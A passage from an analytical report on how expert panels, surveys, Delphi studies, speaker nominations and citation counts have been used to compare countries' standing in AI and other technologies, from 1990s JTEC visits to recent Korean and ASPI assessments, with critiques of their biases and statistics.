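A second panel assessed expert systems, programs that capture the knowledge of human specialists to help with tasks such as diagnosis, planning and scheduling. At the time, they were the most successful commercial product of AI research. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer science professor and one of the inventors of expert systems, chaired the panel. Its report, *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues, 1993), was based on visits to 19 Japanese sites in March 1992 and on contacts with Japanese organisations before and afterwards.

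The panel rated basic research, applied research and applications separately, and distinguished the quantity of work from its quality. Stanford University News Service's *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S* reported the results.

| Stage | Quantity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | United States ahead | United States ahead |
| Applied research and development | Roughly equal | Japan ahead |
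| Applications | Equal relative to the size of each economy | Equal |

Japan also led in connecting expert systems to other software, in using them in consumer products, and in the support available to companies that wanted to build new ones. The number of Japanese applications was growing faster than the number of American ones. Feigenbaum described the Japanese position in applications as good and improving, and the American one as "good but getting worse".

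Stanford's headline reported only the result for applications and generalized it from expert systems to AI as a whole. Readers who saw only the headline would have missed the American lead in basic research and the Japanese lead in applied work.

Parity in the number of applications also depends on the panel's adjustment for each country's gross domestic product. The American economy was larger, so the United States still had more expert systems in total. The adjusted figure is the right one for measuring how readily firms adopted the technology, but the total would be a better guide to how much experience a country had gained from building such systems.

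Feigenbaum attributed Japan's strength in applications to the way its companies worked. Large computer makers such as Hitachi and Fujitsu sold expert-system software and helped customers use it, whereas large American manufacturers offered little software and almost no support. He also cited Sekisui Heim, a maker of modular houses that first learned about expert systems in 1984. It became the majority owner of a small AI company and spent about $3.5 million bringing expert systems into its manufacturing, which it estimated was saving it about $8 million a year. The example makes the panel's finding on applications more concrete, but the savings are self-reported and come from a single company that Feigenbaum chose to illustrate his point.

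The procedure was slow. The panel visited Japan in March 1992, the final report came out in May 1993, and Feigenbaum presented it to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in February 1994. A 14-month delay between visit and publication matters more in a fast-moving field. At the recent frontier pace of 14 points a year on the ECI, the leader would gain about 16 points in that time, three times the gap between Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the leading model on the day of Kimi K3's release.

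### Robotics, 2005 to 2006

JTEC's successor, the World Technology Evaluation Center (WTEC), applied the same approach to more countries. For its robotics study, six experts visited more than 50 laboratories and compared the United States, Japan, Korea and Western Europe, as USC Viterbi School (2005) reported when the panel was about to present its findings. George Bekey, an emeritus professor at the school, chaired the panel.

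*Robotics*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, summarises the report that WTEC published in 2006. The panel found that the United States led in outdoor navigation, in robot architectures (which integrate a robot's control, structure and computation) and in applications to space, defence and underwater systems. Japan and Korea led in robot mobility and humanlike robots, and Europe led in some other areas. The panel credited both the United States and the two Asian countries with leading in "some aspects" of service and personal robots, so the leader varied even within that small part of robotics.

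Japan and Korea were already ahead of the United States in humanlike robots, so there was no single American lead in robotics. USC announced more simply that the American technological lead was shrinking fast, which may well have been true in some areas.

The people who rate a field often have a stake in what others conclude from the ratings. Yuan Zheng, who was lead author on WTEC's chapter on biological and medical robots, considered the United States the world leader in robotic systems for tasks such as surgery and DNA sequencing. In Ohio State's *Report: US May Lose Lead in Biomedical Robotics*, he warned that the country would probably have to start relying on foreign technology unless the government increased funding for robotics research. Zheng was a robotics researcher, so more funding could benefit his own field. This does not make him wrong, and researchers in the same subject are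 usually the best judges of a laboratory's work. But a panel's warnings about a shrinking lead deserve more scrutiny than its descriptions of what it saw. National bias is a separate problem and can affect even raters with nothing to gain.

### What visitors could learn, and what hosts could keep back

Before JTEC began, Gamota expected information about Japanese research to be hard to find. After eight years he believed that more was available in English than Americans could hope to use. Visitors therefore benefited less from access to documents than from questioning the people who did the work, seeing whether a factory really used a technology, and trying systems for themselves.

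The machine translation panel brought its own texts on its visits in November 1990, and the hosts interrupted their prepared demonstrations to run them. Carbonell and colleagues printed three machine translations of one English text into Japanese and three of one Japanese text into English, so readers could compare them. A company can rehearse a demonstration until it works, but it has less chance to prepare for a text it has never seen. With only a few texts, the panel could detect a system that worked only on its maker's examples, but it could not rank several good systems with much confidence.

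The panel had little time for such checks. It visited 25 sites that week, an average of five per working day, so it must have split up or kept many visits brief. Individual members went to three more. When the report compared the properties of translation systems, it listed only the systems for which the panel had the relevant information, so the set of systems changed from one comparison to the next. A system missing from a list might have lacked the property, or the visitors might not have had time to ask about it.

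Gamota also claimed that visits changed the minds of sceptical experts, such as a respected academic and a senior manager from a leading industrial laboratory. He said both were reluctant to join a panel because they thought they already knew what was happening in Japan, but that the visits completely changed their attitudes. The manager had been to Japan once before and afterwards went at least twice a year.

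This is an anecdote from the programme's organiser, who called JTEC "one of the best programs around" and acknowledged his own role in starting it. Two converts among more than 120 authors don't show how often a visit changed an expert's opinion, or whether the new opinion was more accurate. A well-run tour of a country's best laboratories could lead visitors to overrate the country. JTEC could easily have tested whether the visits helped by asking panellists to record their ratings before and after the trip, then comparing both sets with what happened later.

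The panels were also limited because they visited only one of the two countries. Panellists rated the United States largely from what they already knew, although a lead depends equally on both countries. If a panellist's estimates of the American and Japanese levels each have a standard error of 1 point, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the lead is √(1² + 1²), or 1.41 points. If the visit halves the error for Japan, the standard error of the lead falls to √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12 points, which is only about a fifth lower. Even if the panellist knew Japan's level exactly, the standard error of the lead would still be 1 point.

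The American panelists may have known less about American companies than about Japanese ones. William Holton, who chaired a panel on computer-aided manufacturing and design in the semiconductor industry, told Gamota that some Japanese industrial laboratories had been more forthcoming than the American companies he worked for. The hardest visits to arrange in Japan were to the subsidiaries of American firms. If Japanese hosts showed a panel unpublished work while American firms kept theirs private, the panel would tend to overestimate Japan's relative position.

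Opinions formed on early visits could also determine where later teams went. The first JTEC teams found Japanese universities so disappointing that for a long time few later teams wanted to visit them except for social calls. That left more time for industrial laboratories, but it also meant that improvements in university research could go unnoticed for years. Later teams did find steady improvement. A panel can reduce this problem by reserving a few visits for places it expects to be weak.

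Relying on local help carried a similar risk. Makoto Nagao, a Japanese professor, arranged many of the machine translation panel's visits, met its members several times during the week and commented in detail on a draft of their report. The panel credited him with making the trip far more productive. But if he overlooked an important laboratory, the panel might not have visited it, and he might not have noticed the omission when he reviewed the draft.

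Hosts decided what visitors could see and, to some extent, what they could publish. Gamota found that companies kept their secrets but generally shared early research in full, and to his surprise they even discussed some competitive work. Several times, a host wrote to the panel after a visit to ask it to leave a proprietary technology out of the report. In those cases, a rating could rest on evidence that nobody else could check. The panel could not allow for projects that hosts never mentioned. A successful test of a system during a visit was good evidence that the laboratory had reached at least that level, but the laboratory might have had better systems that the panel did not see.

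## Surveys that ask experts to score countries

A survey costs less than a visiting panel and can reach many more experts, but they answer from what they already know instead of going to look at the rival's work. The organisers decide whether experts answer with a score, a phrase, a percentage or a number of years, and that choice limits what a reader can learn from the result.

### Scores from 1 to 10

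In 1986, the American magazine *Fortune* asked ten people in each of four fields to score the state of research and development in four regions from 1 to 10. The raters were scholars, business executives, government officials and foundation leaders. *Japan's Unique Capability to Innovate* (Kodama, 1992) reprinted the results.

| Region | Computers, chips and factory automation | Life sciences | Advanced materials | Optoelectronics |
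|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.9 | 8.9 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Japan | 7.3 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Western Europe | 4.4 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Soviet Union | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The United States came first in every field except optoelectronics, the combination of light and electronics used in optical-fibre communication. According to the magazine, everyone conceded that Japan led there.

The 1986 survey had no separate column for AI. The closest field combined computers, chips and factory automation, and a country could easily be strong in one part and weak in another. Raters had to give Japan a single number for the whole field, even if they already knew its hardware was stronger than its software. Three years later, JTEC's computing panel found Japan at least level in most hardware and clearly behind in software.

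The American score of 9.9 was also close to the maximum of 10. If all ten raters answered in whole numbers, nine gave the United States a 10 and one gave it a 9. The score could rise by only 0.1 in a later poll, however much American computing improved, so that poll could show the lead growing by more than that only if raters gave the other regions lower scores.

Kodama divided Japan's scores by the American ones and got 0.82 for advanced materials, 0.74 for computers and 0.64 for life sciences. He took the first figure as an early sign that Japan's materials industries were no longer much weaker than its manufacturers. But ratios are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1, because a region with no ability would still get a point. For example, the Soviet Union's score in computers was 15% of the American score, but subtracting 1 from both scores reduces the figure to 6%. Kodama's three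 fields stay in the same order after this correction, so his ranking is more reliable than his ratios. Neither can be converted into a lag in months or years.

### Verbal grades

The US government used phrases instead of scores in its National Critical Technologies Report of 1995. The chapter on computing, the White House's *Information and Communication*, graded the United States against Japan and Europe in a long list of technologies, including these:

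| Technology | Grade |
|---|---|
| Data storage | Slight American lead |
| Data compression | Slight American lead |
| Signal conditioning | United States on a par with Europe and Japan |
| Advanced memory chips | Japan, Korea, Europe and the United States about equal |
| Robotics | Rough parity |
| Image processing for laser scanners | Slight Japanese lead |
| Manufacture of flat-panel displays | Substantial Japanese lead |

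Such phrases are easy to understand but have no fixed size. "Slight" could mean three months to one reader and a year to another.

The grades are more useful where the chapter also gives the evidence for them. In the mid-1980s, Korea's Samsung began making a million 256K memory chips a month two and a half years after the Japanese leaders. Later, it was the first company to make a million 16M chips a month. Anyone with the production figures could check both results. The 256K result is a time lag in the strict sense, because it measures how long ago the leaders had reached the same point.

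Robotics and AI appear under the heading of intelligent complex adaptive systems. The grade of rough parity in robotics covered repeatability, accuracy, mobility and speed of motion, but the regions had different strengths. The United States excelled in systems integration, robot control, sensors and vision software, and Japan in hardware such as manipulators and motors. Some industry experts thought Europe had the best recognition algorithms for vision systems. Despite the rough parity in technology, European and Japanese companies dominated the world market for robots.

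For AI, the White House relied on Feigenbaum's panel, which had visited Japan in March 1992. The White House reported that, according to the panel, the United States led or roughly matched Japan in about as many areas of knowledge-based systems as it trailed in. It added that Japan was strongest in applying fuzzy logic to consumer products and control systems. It also described the assessment as still current, and so presented a three-year-old observation as the state of the field in 1995. The White House considered top European institutions, such as the University of Edinburgh, comparable to the best American ones but ahead in no area, and it found less depth and breadth in Europe overall.

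The chapter's opening summary is more favorable to the United States, placing it ahead or level in almost all fields of information and communication except displays and scanning. The summary leaves out Japan's lead in about half the areas of knowledge-based systems.

### How American companies and universities saw their own country

Unlike a verbal grade, a count of opinions shows how many experts agreed. The US Department of Commerce published such a count in its 1994 study *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*. The department sent a questionnaire to organisations working on AI, and 34 companies and 22 universities gave their view of America's international standing.

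| American standing in AI | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | 3 | 2 |
| Leading, but losing ground in some areas | 4 | 1 |
| Leading, but losing ground in most areas | 7 | 3 |
| Lead eroding, behind in some areas | 17 | 13 |
| Lead eroding, behind in more and more areas | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 34 | 22 |

Twenty of the 34 companies (59%) and 16 of the 22 universities (73%) chose one of the last two answers, which put the United States behind in at least some areas. With so few respondents, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

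These results are less gloomy than they look, because the department listed 22 areas of AI, from theorem proving to speech recognition. If a country led in 21 of them, a respondent who knew about the exception would still have had reason to choose one of the last two answers.

The wording also pushed respondents towards reporting a decline. All five answers in the table started from an American lead, and in four of them the country was losing ground. No answer fitted a respondent who thought that the lead was growing, or one who thought that the United States had always trailed in fuzzy logic but was holding its position elsewhere. The finding that 51 of 56 respondents saw some loss of ground is therefore weak evidence about the direction of change.

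The comments are more informative because they name subfields. Universities said that the United States was behind or starting to fall behind, particularly relative to Japan, in these areas:

- AI in consumer products
- connecting expert systems to conventional software
- very large knowledge bases
- business investment in knowledge-based technology
- computers designed to reason over large volumes of data

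They also thought Germany was beginning to pull ahead in some areas of knowledge representation and reasoning. Various companies named aspects of robotics, neural networks, expert systems and machine learning. Most of the key people in inductive logic programming, a machine learning method that infers logical rules from examples, were in Europe and Australia. Unlike an answer such as "lead eroding", that claim could be tested by listing the main researchers and where they worked.

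Both groups agreed that the United States was behind Japan in nearly every aspect of fuzzy logic. Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true, so a washing machine can treat its water as fairly dirty instead of choosing between clean and dirty. The department described it as an American invention that Japanese companies had put into camcorders, lifts, brakes and many other products. Although the American lag was clearest in this subfield, it was still a minor one commercially. North American vendors of fuzzy logic earned about $6 million in 1993, compared with $150 million for vendors of knowledge-based systems, but the first figure leaves out software that companies developed for themselves or embedded in other products.

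Many respondents had a financial interest in the result. The federal government provided about 80% of universities' research funding and paid for about 75% of research at AI companies. A report of a shrinking lead would help both groups argue for continued funding, especially when cuts to the defence budget were threatening their largest source of money.

### How a Delphi survey works

In the surveys described so far, no expert had to respond to another's answer. A Delphi survey adds that step. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s, and it usually works like this:

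1. The organisers send the same questions to a group of experts, who answer separately.
2. The organisers summarise the answers, often as a median and a range, and return the summary without names. They may include the reasons that experts gave.
3. Each expert can revise an answer or keep it, and the organisers repeat the process until the answers change little.

Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with a senior colleague and to change their minds without embarrassment. But agreement in the final round doesn't prove the estimate is accurate. Suppose five experts estimate a country's lag at 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 4 years. After seeing that the median is 1 year, they answer 1, 1, 1, 1.5 and 2 in the second round. The range has shrunk from 3.5 years to 1, but the median has not moved. If the true lag is 4 years, the only expert who was right has moved toward the majority, and the group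 looks more certain of a wrong answer.

The result could be very different if the organisers also circulated the experts' reasons. The expert who said 4 years might explain that she had tested the leader's unreleased system, and the others might then move towards her. A Delphi survey can spread knowledge that only one member has, but members who see only the median have no reason to trust the outlier.

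### South Korea's percentages and years

South Korea has used Delphi surveys to compare itself with the United States, the European Union, Japan and China. The Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP) runs the evaluation every two years under a national law on science and technology. The 2022 edition combined Delphi surveys with an analysis of papers and patents and covered 136 technologies in 11 fields, according to Asia Economy's *The US Leads in Technology Level*. The 2024 edition, which the government reported in February 2026, surveyed 1,180 experts on the same number of technologies, according to Chinascope's *South Korea Falls Further Behind China in Core Technology Race*. If each expert rated one technology, each technology had fewer than nine experts on average, slightly fewer than *Fortune* had for a whole field.

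KISTEP sets the American level at 100%. Across all 136 technologies, the 2024 edition put the European Union at 93.8%, China at 86.8%, Japan at 86.2% and South Korea at 82.8%. In AI, South Korea was at 80.6% and 2.1 years behind the United States, while China was at 93%, according to The Korea Herald's *Reversal of tech tide*. KBS World's Chinese-language report *韩中主要技术水平差距进一步拉大 二次电池被反超* put South Korea 1.2 years behind China in AI. Subtracting that from the 2.1 years puts China about 0.9 years behind the United States.

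A second Korean agency, the Institute of Information & Communications Technology Planning & Evaluation (IITP), covers information technology in more detail, combining a large expert survey with in-depth evaluation by specialists. Bong (봉, 2024) collected its AI results for 2018 to 2022 in *우리나라 및 주요국 인공지능(AI) 기술수준의 최근 변화 추이*. IITP divides AI into three subfields, whose names translate literally as learning intelligence, single intelligence and composite intelligence. The United States led in all three in 2022. The average in the last column is calculated from Bong's figures.

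| Years behind the United States, 2022 | Learning | Single | Composite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Europe | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| South Korea | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Japan | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

China was the closest follower on average and in two of the three subfields, but it came last in composite intelligence, which the average does not show.

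Scores also varied by stage of development, more for Europe than for China. In basic research, Europe scored 95.7% of the American level and China 92.0%. In commercialisation, China scored 92.9% and Europe 88.8%, just ahead of South Korea at 88.6%.

The changes over time are less convincing. China's figure for single intelligence fell from 1.2 years in 2018 to 0.3 in 2019, then stayed at 0.3 for the next three years. Europe's figure for composite intelligence fell from 1.5 to 0.5 and also stayed there. These drops could reflect progress made in one large step, or a change in the raters or the questions. The 2018 raters put South Korea exactly 2.0 years behind in all three subfields, which suggests that they barely distinguished between the subfields.

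The Korean figures in years also differ from the time lag, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's present level. Bong defines IITP's figure as the time a country is expected to need to reach the leader's level at the date of the survey. If the follower is G points behind and gains r points a year, that is

G/r years

The time lag is G/g, where g is the leader's yearly gain. If the gap G is 5 points, the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower gains 16, the Korean figure is 3.8 months and the time lag is 4.3 months. If the follower gains only 7 points a year, the Korean figure rises to 8.6 months and the time lag stays the same. A Korean expert who becomes more optimistic about a country's future progress will therefore place it closer to the United States, even if neither country's systems have changed.

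KBS World reported that South Korea would need 2.8 years to catch up with the American level across all technologies. That could only be the level the United States had already reached, so the figure, like the time lag, is not a forecast of when South Korea will match the United States.

The same definition lets us infer how fast the experts expected South Korea to progress. In AI, it was 19.4 percentage points behind and needed 2.1 years, a pace of about 9 points a year. Across all technologies, it was 17.2 points behind and needed 2.8 years, or about 6 points a year. If the experts answered consistently about percentages and years, they expected South Korea to advance about 50% faster in AI than in technology as a whole.

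### Why the Korean surveys disagree

The two Korean agencies gave similar ratings to China's AI and very different ones to South Korea's.

| Country | IITP, 2022 | KISTEP, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 92.5%, 0.8 years behind | 93%, about 0.9 years behind |
| South Korea | 88.9%, 1.3 years behind | 80.6%, 2.1 years behind |

The results probably differ because the agencies counted different things as AI, asked different people or combined the answers differently. The surveys also describe different years, and South Korea may have fallen further behind the United States between them. But a drop of more than 8 percentage points in two years would be large, particularly since IITP's score for South Korea rose 7.3 points between 2018 and 2022.

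The difference matters for policy because officials tend to quote one number. In February 2025, a year before the government reported KISTEP's result, science minister Yoo Sang-im told a parliamentary committee that South Korea was 1.3 years behind the United States in AI and a year behind Europe, according to Asia Economy's *Yoo Sang-im "Korean AI Technology One Year Behind Europe... Radical Support Needed"*. He was asking for "bold support" at the time. His figure for the gap with the United States matches IITP's average for 2022, but the same data put South Korea only about three months behind Europe.

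For technology as a whole, the choice of technologies surveyed can make an even larger difference. Asia Economy's *Korean Industrial Technology Level 0.9 Years Behind the US* reports that KEIT, an agency for industrial technology, put South Korea 0.9 years behind the United States in 2023. KISTEP put the gap at 3.2 years for 2022. KEIT covered 25 industrial sectors, including displays and batteries, in which South Korea was among the world's best. KISTEP's list includes national research priorities such as aerospace, where South Korea reached 59.3% of the American level in 2024.

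The list of technologies can also change between editions. KISTEP's evaluation for 2020 covered 120 technologies, according to Kim's *Korean Technology Level, 3.3 Years Behind the US... Similar Level to China*. The 2022 edition covered 136, and in it China overtook South Korea for the first time. At least 16 entries were new, which may explain some of the change. China was only 0.2 years ahead, a gap small enough for the new entries to affect the ranking.

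In 2026, Chinascope and The Korea Herald also reported a small difference as China edging ahead, after KISTEP put China at 91.5% and South Korea at 91.2% in semiconductors and displays. A difference of 0.3 percentage points is too small to separate two countries in a survey of opinions. The change in rechargeable batteries was more substantial. South Korea led China by 0.9 years in 2022 and trailed by 0.2 years in 2024, a swing of 1.1 years.

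KISTEP also asked 39 domestic experts about advanced fields in more detail. They rated South Korea behind China in basic capability in every area of semiconductors, according to Asia Economy's *'Thought Korea Would Lead' Shock*. In one type of memory chip, South Korea scored 90.9% and China 94.1%, but the Korea Herald described South Korea as dominant in memory chips. These assessments can both be true if the experts were judging research and the newspaper was judging production.

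If most of the 1,180 experts in the main survey were Korean as well, their answers are an outside rating of the United States and China, but not of South Korea. Korean experts have less reason to favour the United States or China than their own country. This may be why the agencies agreed closely on China's AI but poorly on South Korea's, though two surveys are too few to establish it.

### When experts repeat what everyone says

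All these surveys depend on experts knowing more than the public, and Seki doubted in 1992 that they always did. Organisers often divide technology into fields, send questionnaires to experts in each and ask whether a country is superior, even or inferior. They rely on opinions because good indicators are hard to find, companies keep their data secret, and a country's ability depends on too many factors to measure them all. But an expert may know only part of what the question covers, particularly when a product combines technologies from several industries. Seki argued that the answer then depends heavily on views spread by the mass media, and that those views may go unchecked. Readers of the survey can't tell from an answer of "superior" whether the expert has used the rival's machines or only read about them in a newspaper.

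The companies and universities that answered the Commerce survey may have been repeating the popular idea at the time that Americans invented things and the Japanese sold them. They agreed that the United States was significantly behind the rest of the world in commercialising AI, yet the department estimated that the American AI market was about twice the size of all the others combined. The department explained the mismatch by saying that other countries seemed to be adopting AI faster, but that would shrink an American lead without putting the country behind.

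Experts can also repeat one another's findings. In May 1993, Feigenbaum's panel reported that Japan led in connecting expert systems to other software and in using them in consumer products. The universities named the same two areas in the 1994 survey, and the White House cited the panel in 1995. A reader could mistake these for three independent findings, although the universities may have seen the Japanese products for themselves.

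Asking narrower questions partly addresses Seki's objection. *Fortune*'s raters had to judge computers, chips and factory automation together, and he thought experts were least able to answer that kind of question from their own knowledge. KISTEP's 136 technologies make it easier to ask each expert about a familiar subject. IITP's three broad subfields are an improvement on AI as a whole, but someone who works on speech recognition may still know little about the rest of that subfield.

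Kodama described a Japanese survey that avoided the problem by asking scientists and engineers which fields other than their own they most wanted to see advance. The organisers sent questionnaires to 490 people at 231 companies and got 149 back. Asked about the next five years, 72% of those outside electronics chose electronics, while only 11% of those outside biotechnology chose biotechnology. Engineers know which advances their own work needs, even if they don't know which country is ahead. But the survey measured demand for technology, so it can't show which country leads.

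Evidence from outside the survey also helps, such as KISTEP's papers and patents, which don't come from newspapers but have their own weaknesses. Cho (조), in *인공지능 분야에 대한 국가 기술수준 다차원 평가 실증 연구*, calculated separate scores for AI from papers, patents and expert opinion before combining them, so any disagreement between the three was visible. About ten experts from industry, universities and research institutes agreed on the expert score through detailed discussion. If a member of such a group knows better and is willing to speak, they can challenge a common belief during the discussion. The papers and patents covered 2005 to 2016, so much of that evidence was already old.

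Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry assessed products in its 1988 survey on performance, reliability and price; key technologies on three other criteria; and research potential on five more. The white paper printed only simple averages, which, according to Seki, removed vital information. For the next survey, the ministry planned to cover about 20 products, chosen by market size, and to collect as many indicators as possible for each.

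Even with better questions and more indicators, organisers still have to decide which technologies to ask about. Seki cited a US Department of Defense plan that rated countries in optics, although some experts thought that devices could meet some of the same performance targets without optics. The Commerce survey's finding on fuzzy logic has the same limitation, because a country can trail in one method and still build equally good products with another. Today's frontier models are neural networks that owe little to fuzzy logic.

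## Speaker nominations and citation counts

In the virtual congress, experts name the people they consider best in a subfield by choosing whom they would invite to speak at an imaginary conference. The organisers then count where those people work. Citation counts need no survey, because researchers already cite work they find useful. Both methods are easier for experts than rating a whole country, but they depend on research that other people have been able to see.

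### The National Academies' experiments

In 1993, a joint committee of the US National Academies proposed that the United States should be among the world leaders in every major field of science. It considered spending and numbers of scientists poor measures of leadership and wanted expert panels to compare countries instead. The committee tried this in three fields and reported the results in *Experiments in International Benchmarking of US Research Fields* (2000).

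The mathematics panel had 12 members, the materials science and engineering panel 13 and the immunology panel 14. About half the members were American academics in the field. The others were researchers from outside the United States (three on each panel), people from industry or specialists in related subjects.

The panels also had to choose subfields, and the National Academies suggested grouping topics that researchers can move between without leaving their area of expertise. A country that is strong in such a group can respond quickly to a discovery made elsewhere. The United States did not lead in high-temperature superconductivity, for example, but Americans in neighbouring specialities soon moved into it. Under this rule, two kinds of AI model could belong to one subfield if the same people can build both, even if benchmarks score them separately.

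No standard list of subfields existed for immunology, so the panel wrote its own. The National Academies' *International Benchmarking of US Immunology Research* describes what it did next:

1. The panel divided immunology into four subfields (cellular immunology, molecular immunology, immunogenetics and clinical aspects) and each subfield into 4 to 10 parts.
2. For each part, it picked 5 to 15 respected leaders from the United States and other countries.
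3. Panel members asked each leader to imagine organising a session on that part at an international congress, and to list 5 to 20 speakers.
4. The panel counted how many of the speakers ran laboratories in the United States.

The American share was 60% to 70% in all four subfields, but closer to 50% in some of their parts, including tumour immunology and inherited immunodeficiency.

The results for individual parts are much less certain than those for subfields, because each part had between 3 and 17 respondents. If three people name ten speakers each, and we treat the 30 names as independent, the standard error of a 65% American share is about 9 points, so 50% is less than two standard errors away. The real error is probably larger, since experts in a small speciality tend to name the same people. The panel acknowledged that it could not test these differences statistically, and relied on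 their agreement with its members' own opinions.

### National bias

The immunology panel soon noticed that American respondents named a higher percentage of Americans than foreign respondents did. The answers also seemed to depend on who asked, because the three foreign panel members often received more foreign names. To correct for this, the panel polled more people until about half the respondents were American.

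If Americans make up a fraction w of the respondents, and the two groups give the United States average shares of a and b, the combined result is

wa + (1 − w)b

Suppose Americans give the United States 75% of the places and foreigners give it 55%. An even mix of respondents would then give it 65%. But across the parts of immunology, the American share of respondents ranged from 41% to 83%, which would produce results from 63% to 72%. Two parts could therefore differ by 8 points solely because of who answered.

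An even mix is a reasonable compromise, but it isn't neutral. If two thirds of the leading immunologists worked in the United States, about two thirds of a random sample of them would too. The two groups may also differ because people know their neighbours' work best, rather than out of loyalty. Publishing the groups' answers separately would let readers see how much they disagree and choose their own weights. The National Academies proposed a similar test, in which two countries would run the same survey and compare the results.

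The committee also concluded that at least a third of each panel should come from abroad. Its own panels were between 21% and 25% foreign, and the groups that selected them had no foreign members. At a National Academies workshop in June 1999, several participants wanted to raise the proportion to half. By then, two of the immunology panel's three foreign members had moved to the United States.

### Scores for materials science

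The materials panel had a larger field to cover. In each of nine subfields, its members asked colleagues for five or six current hot topics and the eight to ten best people in the world. The panel then used the answers to score the United States on two scales from 1 to 5, with three of the points defined as follows:

| Score | Present position | Likely future position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the forefront | Gaining or extending its lead |
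| 3 | Among the world leaders | Maintaining its position |
| 5 | Behind the world leaders | Losing ground |

Like JTEC's charts, these scores separate a country's position from its direction, but they can't be converted into a lag. They also depend more on the panel's judgement than the immunology percentages do, since anyone with the lists of names could recalculate those. Asking about hot topics also left out areas that mattered to industry, such as corrosion, as critics pointed out after the report was published.

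The panel found that the United States was among the leaders in all nine subfields and the leader in some of them. No country led the field as a whole.

The chair of the materials panel, Arden Bement, told the workshop that "you can get 80% of the value in 20% of the time". Each experiment took six to eight months and cost $50,000, with panellists working unpaid. A virtual congress alone took only weeks, while JTEC's study of knowledge-based systems took more than a year. The 80% figure is Bement's impression, and nobody carried out a slower study to check what the quick one missed.

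### Whether nominations and citations confirm each other

The committee reported that nominations, citations and prizes gave similar results in all three fields. In immunology, the American share was similar on most measures. The last figure in this table combines the panel's separate counts for *Blood*, *Cell*, *Immunity*, *Nature* and *Science*.

| Measure | American share |
|---|---|
| Nominated speakers | 60–70% |
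| High-impact papers, 1981–1997 | 63% |
| Citations of those papers | 66% |
| Most-cited authors, 1990–1997 | 72% |
| Immunology papers in five leading journals, 1995–1997 | 62% |

The agreement among these five results is weak confirmation, because different lists can easily produce similar national totals. If about two thirds of the world's prominent immunologists worked in the United States, almost any broad list of them would be about two-thirds American. The lists still differed on who was best, with only 54% of the most-cited authors among the nominated speakers.

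The panel blamed much of this mismatch on the citation database, which left out important journals such as *Cell*. That would explain why some nominated speakers were missing from the list of cited authors. It is a weaker explanation for why cited authors were not nominated, which is what the 54% measures. Some of those authors may have belonged to large teams or done their best work several years earlier.

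Agreement within subfields would be more convincing. The citation database had no breakdown by subfield, but the panel did sort the journal papers, so we can add them up:

| Subfield | American share in five journals | Without *Blood* |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular immunology | 63% | 70% |
| Molecular immunology | 72% | 76% |
| Immunogenetics | 59% | 69% |
| Clinical aspects | 52% | 71% |

The nominations gave the United States 60% to 70% in clinical immunology. The papers roughly agree with this if the journal *Blood* is excluded, but the American lead nearly disappears when it is included.

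The prizes also agree only if winners are counted by where they worked at the time of the study, which was the committee's rule. The panel listed 16 Nobel laureates in immunology, four of them American citizens. It gave a current country for eight of the laureates, and five of those (63%) were in the United States.

Nominations and citation counts could agree perfectly and still share an error. Let T be the true American share, s the shared error, and e₁ and e₂ the separate errors of nominations and citations. The two results are T + s + e₁ and T + s + e₂. Their difference is e₁ − e₂, which doesn't include s, so comparing the results can't reveal the shared error.

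Nominations and citations probably share several sources of error. The experts who nominate speakers read the same English-language journals that the citation database covers and write many of the papers that supply the citations. Fame increases both counts. One workshop participant recalled that the panels "quickly started hitting the same people", and others worried that the choice of respondents could promote an accepted "party line".

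The committee noted that immunology's nominations moved closer to the citation results after the panel added foreign respondents, which suggests that the change reduced national bias. But if the panel used agreement with citations to decide that it had the right mix of respondents, it could not also treat that agreement as independent confirmation. The panel conceded that it could not assess how independent its measures were.

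Mathematics provided a better test because the National Science Foundation ran its own study of the field. Its panel, mostly non-mathematicians, reached similar conclusions about American mathematics and each of its subfields. The two panels probably relied on some of the same reputations, but they had different members and instructions.

### How ASPI counts AI papers by subfield

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, uses citations to compare countries in its Critical Technology Tracker. The tracker covers 74 technologies, including machine learning, natural language processing, computer vision and generative AI. ASPI's *Methodology* (2024) explains how it calculates a country's share:

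1. ASPI searches the Web of Science database for journal and conference papers on the technology.
2. It compares papers published in the same year and keeps the 10% with the most citations. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so comparing across years would be unfair.
3. Each paper is worth one credit, which ASPI divides equally among the authors. If an author lists two institutions, each gets half of that author's credit.
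4. ASPI adds up each country's credits over five years. Dividing by the world total gives the country's share.

If a paper has five authors, three at Tsinghua University in Beijing, one at Stanford and one who lists both, China gets 0.7 of a credit and the United States gets 0.3. Without this division, a paper with 50 authors could count 50 times.

Dividing credit between the two countries matters because they collaborate on many papers. In 2019, 24% of both countries' highly cited AI publications were American-Chinese collaborations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Dividing the credit avoids counting those papers twice, but it can't show which country the ideas came from.

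The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* reported in 2026 that China ranked first in 69 of the 74 technologies in the latest results, which cover papers published from 2021 to 2025. China had just overtaken the United States in natural language processing. The Strategist's *Could've seen it coming* reported that, in the data for 2019 to 2023, the United States still led that subfield by 24.8% to 24.1%, while China led machine learning by 36.5% to 15.4%.

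ASPI also rates the risk that one country will monopolise a technology. The rating is high if the leading country has at least three times the output of the next one and at least eight of the world's top ten institutions. Four AI technologies led by China now have a high rating. Machine learning and advanced data analytics are new to the group, while computer vision and generative AI already had this rating in The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025). Because the rating is based on published papers, which researchers in other countries can read and use, it is better evidence of where expertise is concentrated than of who can deny it to others.

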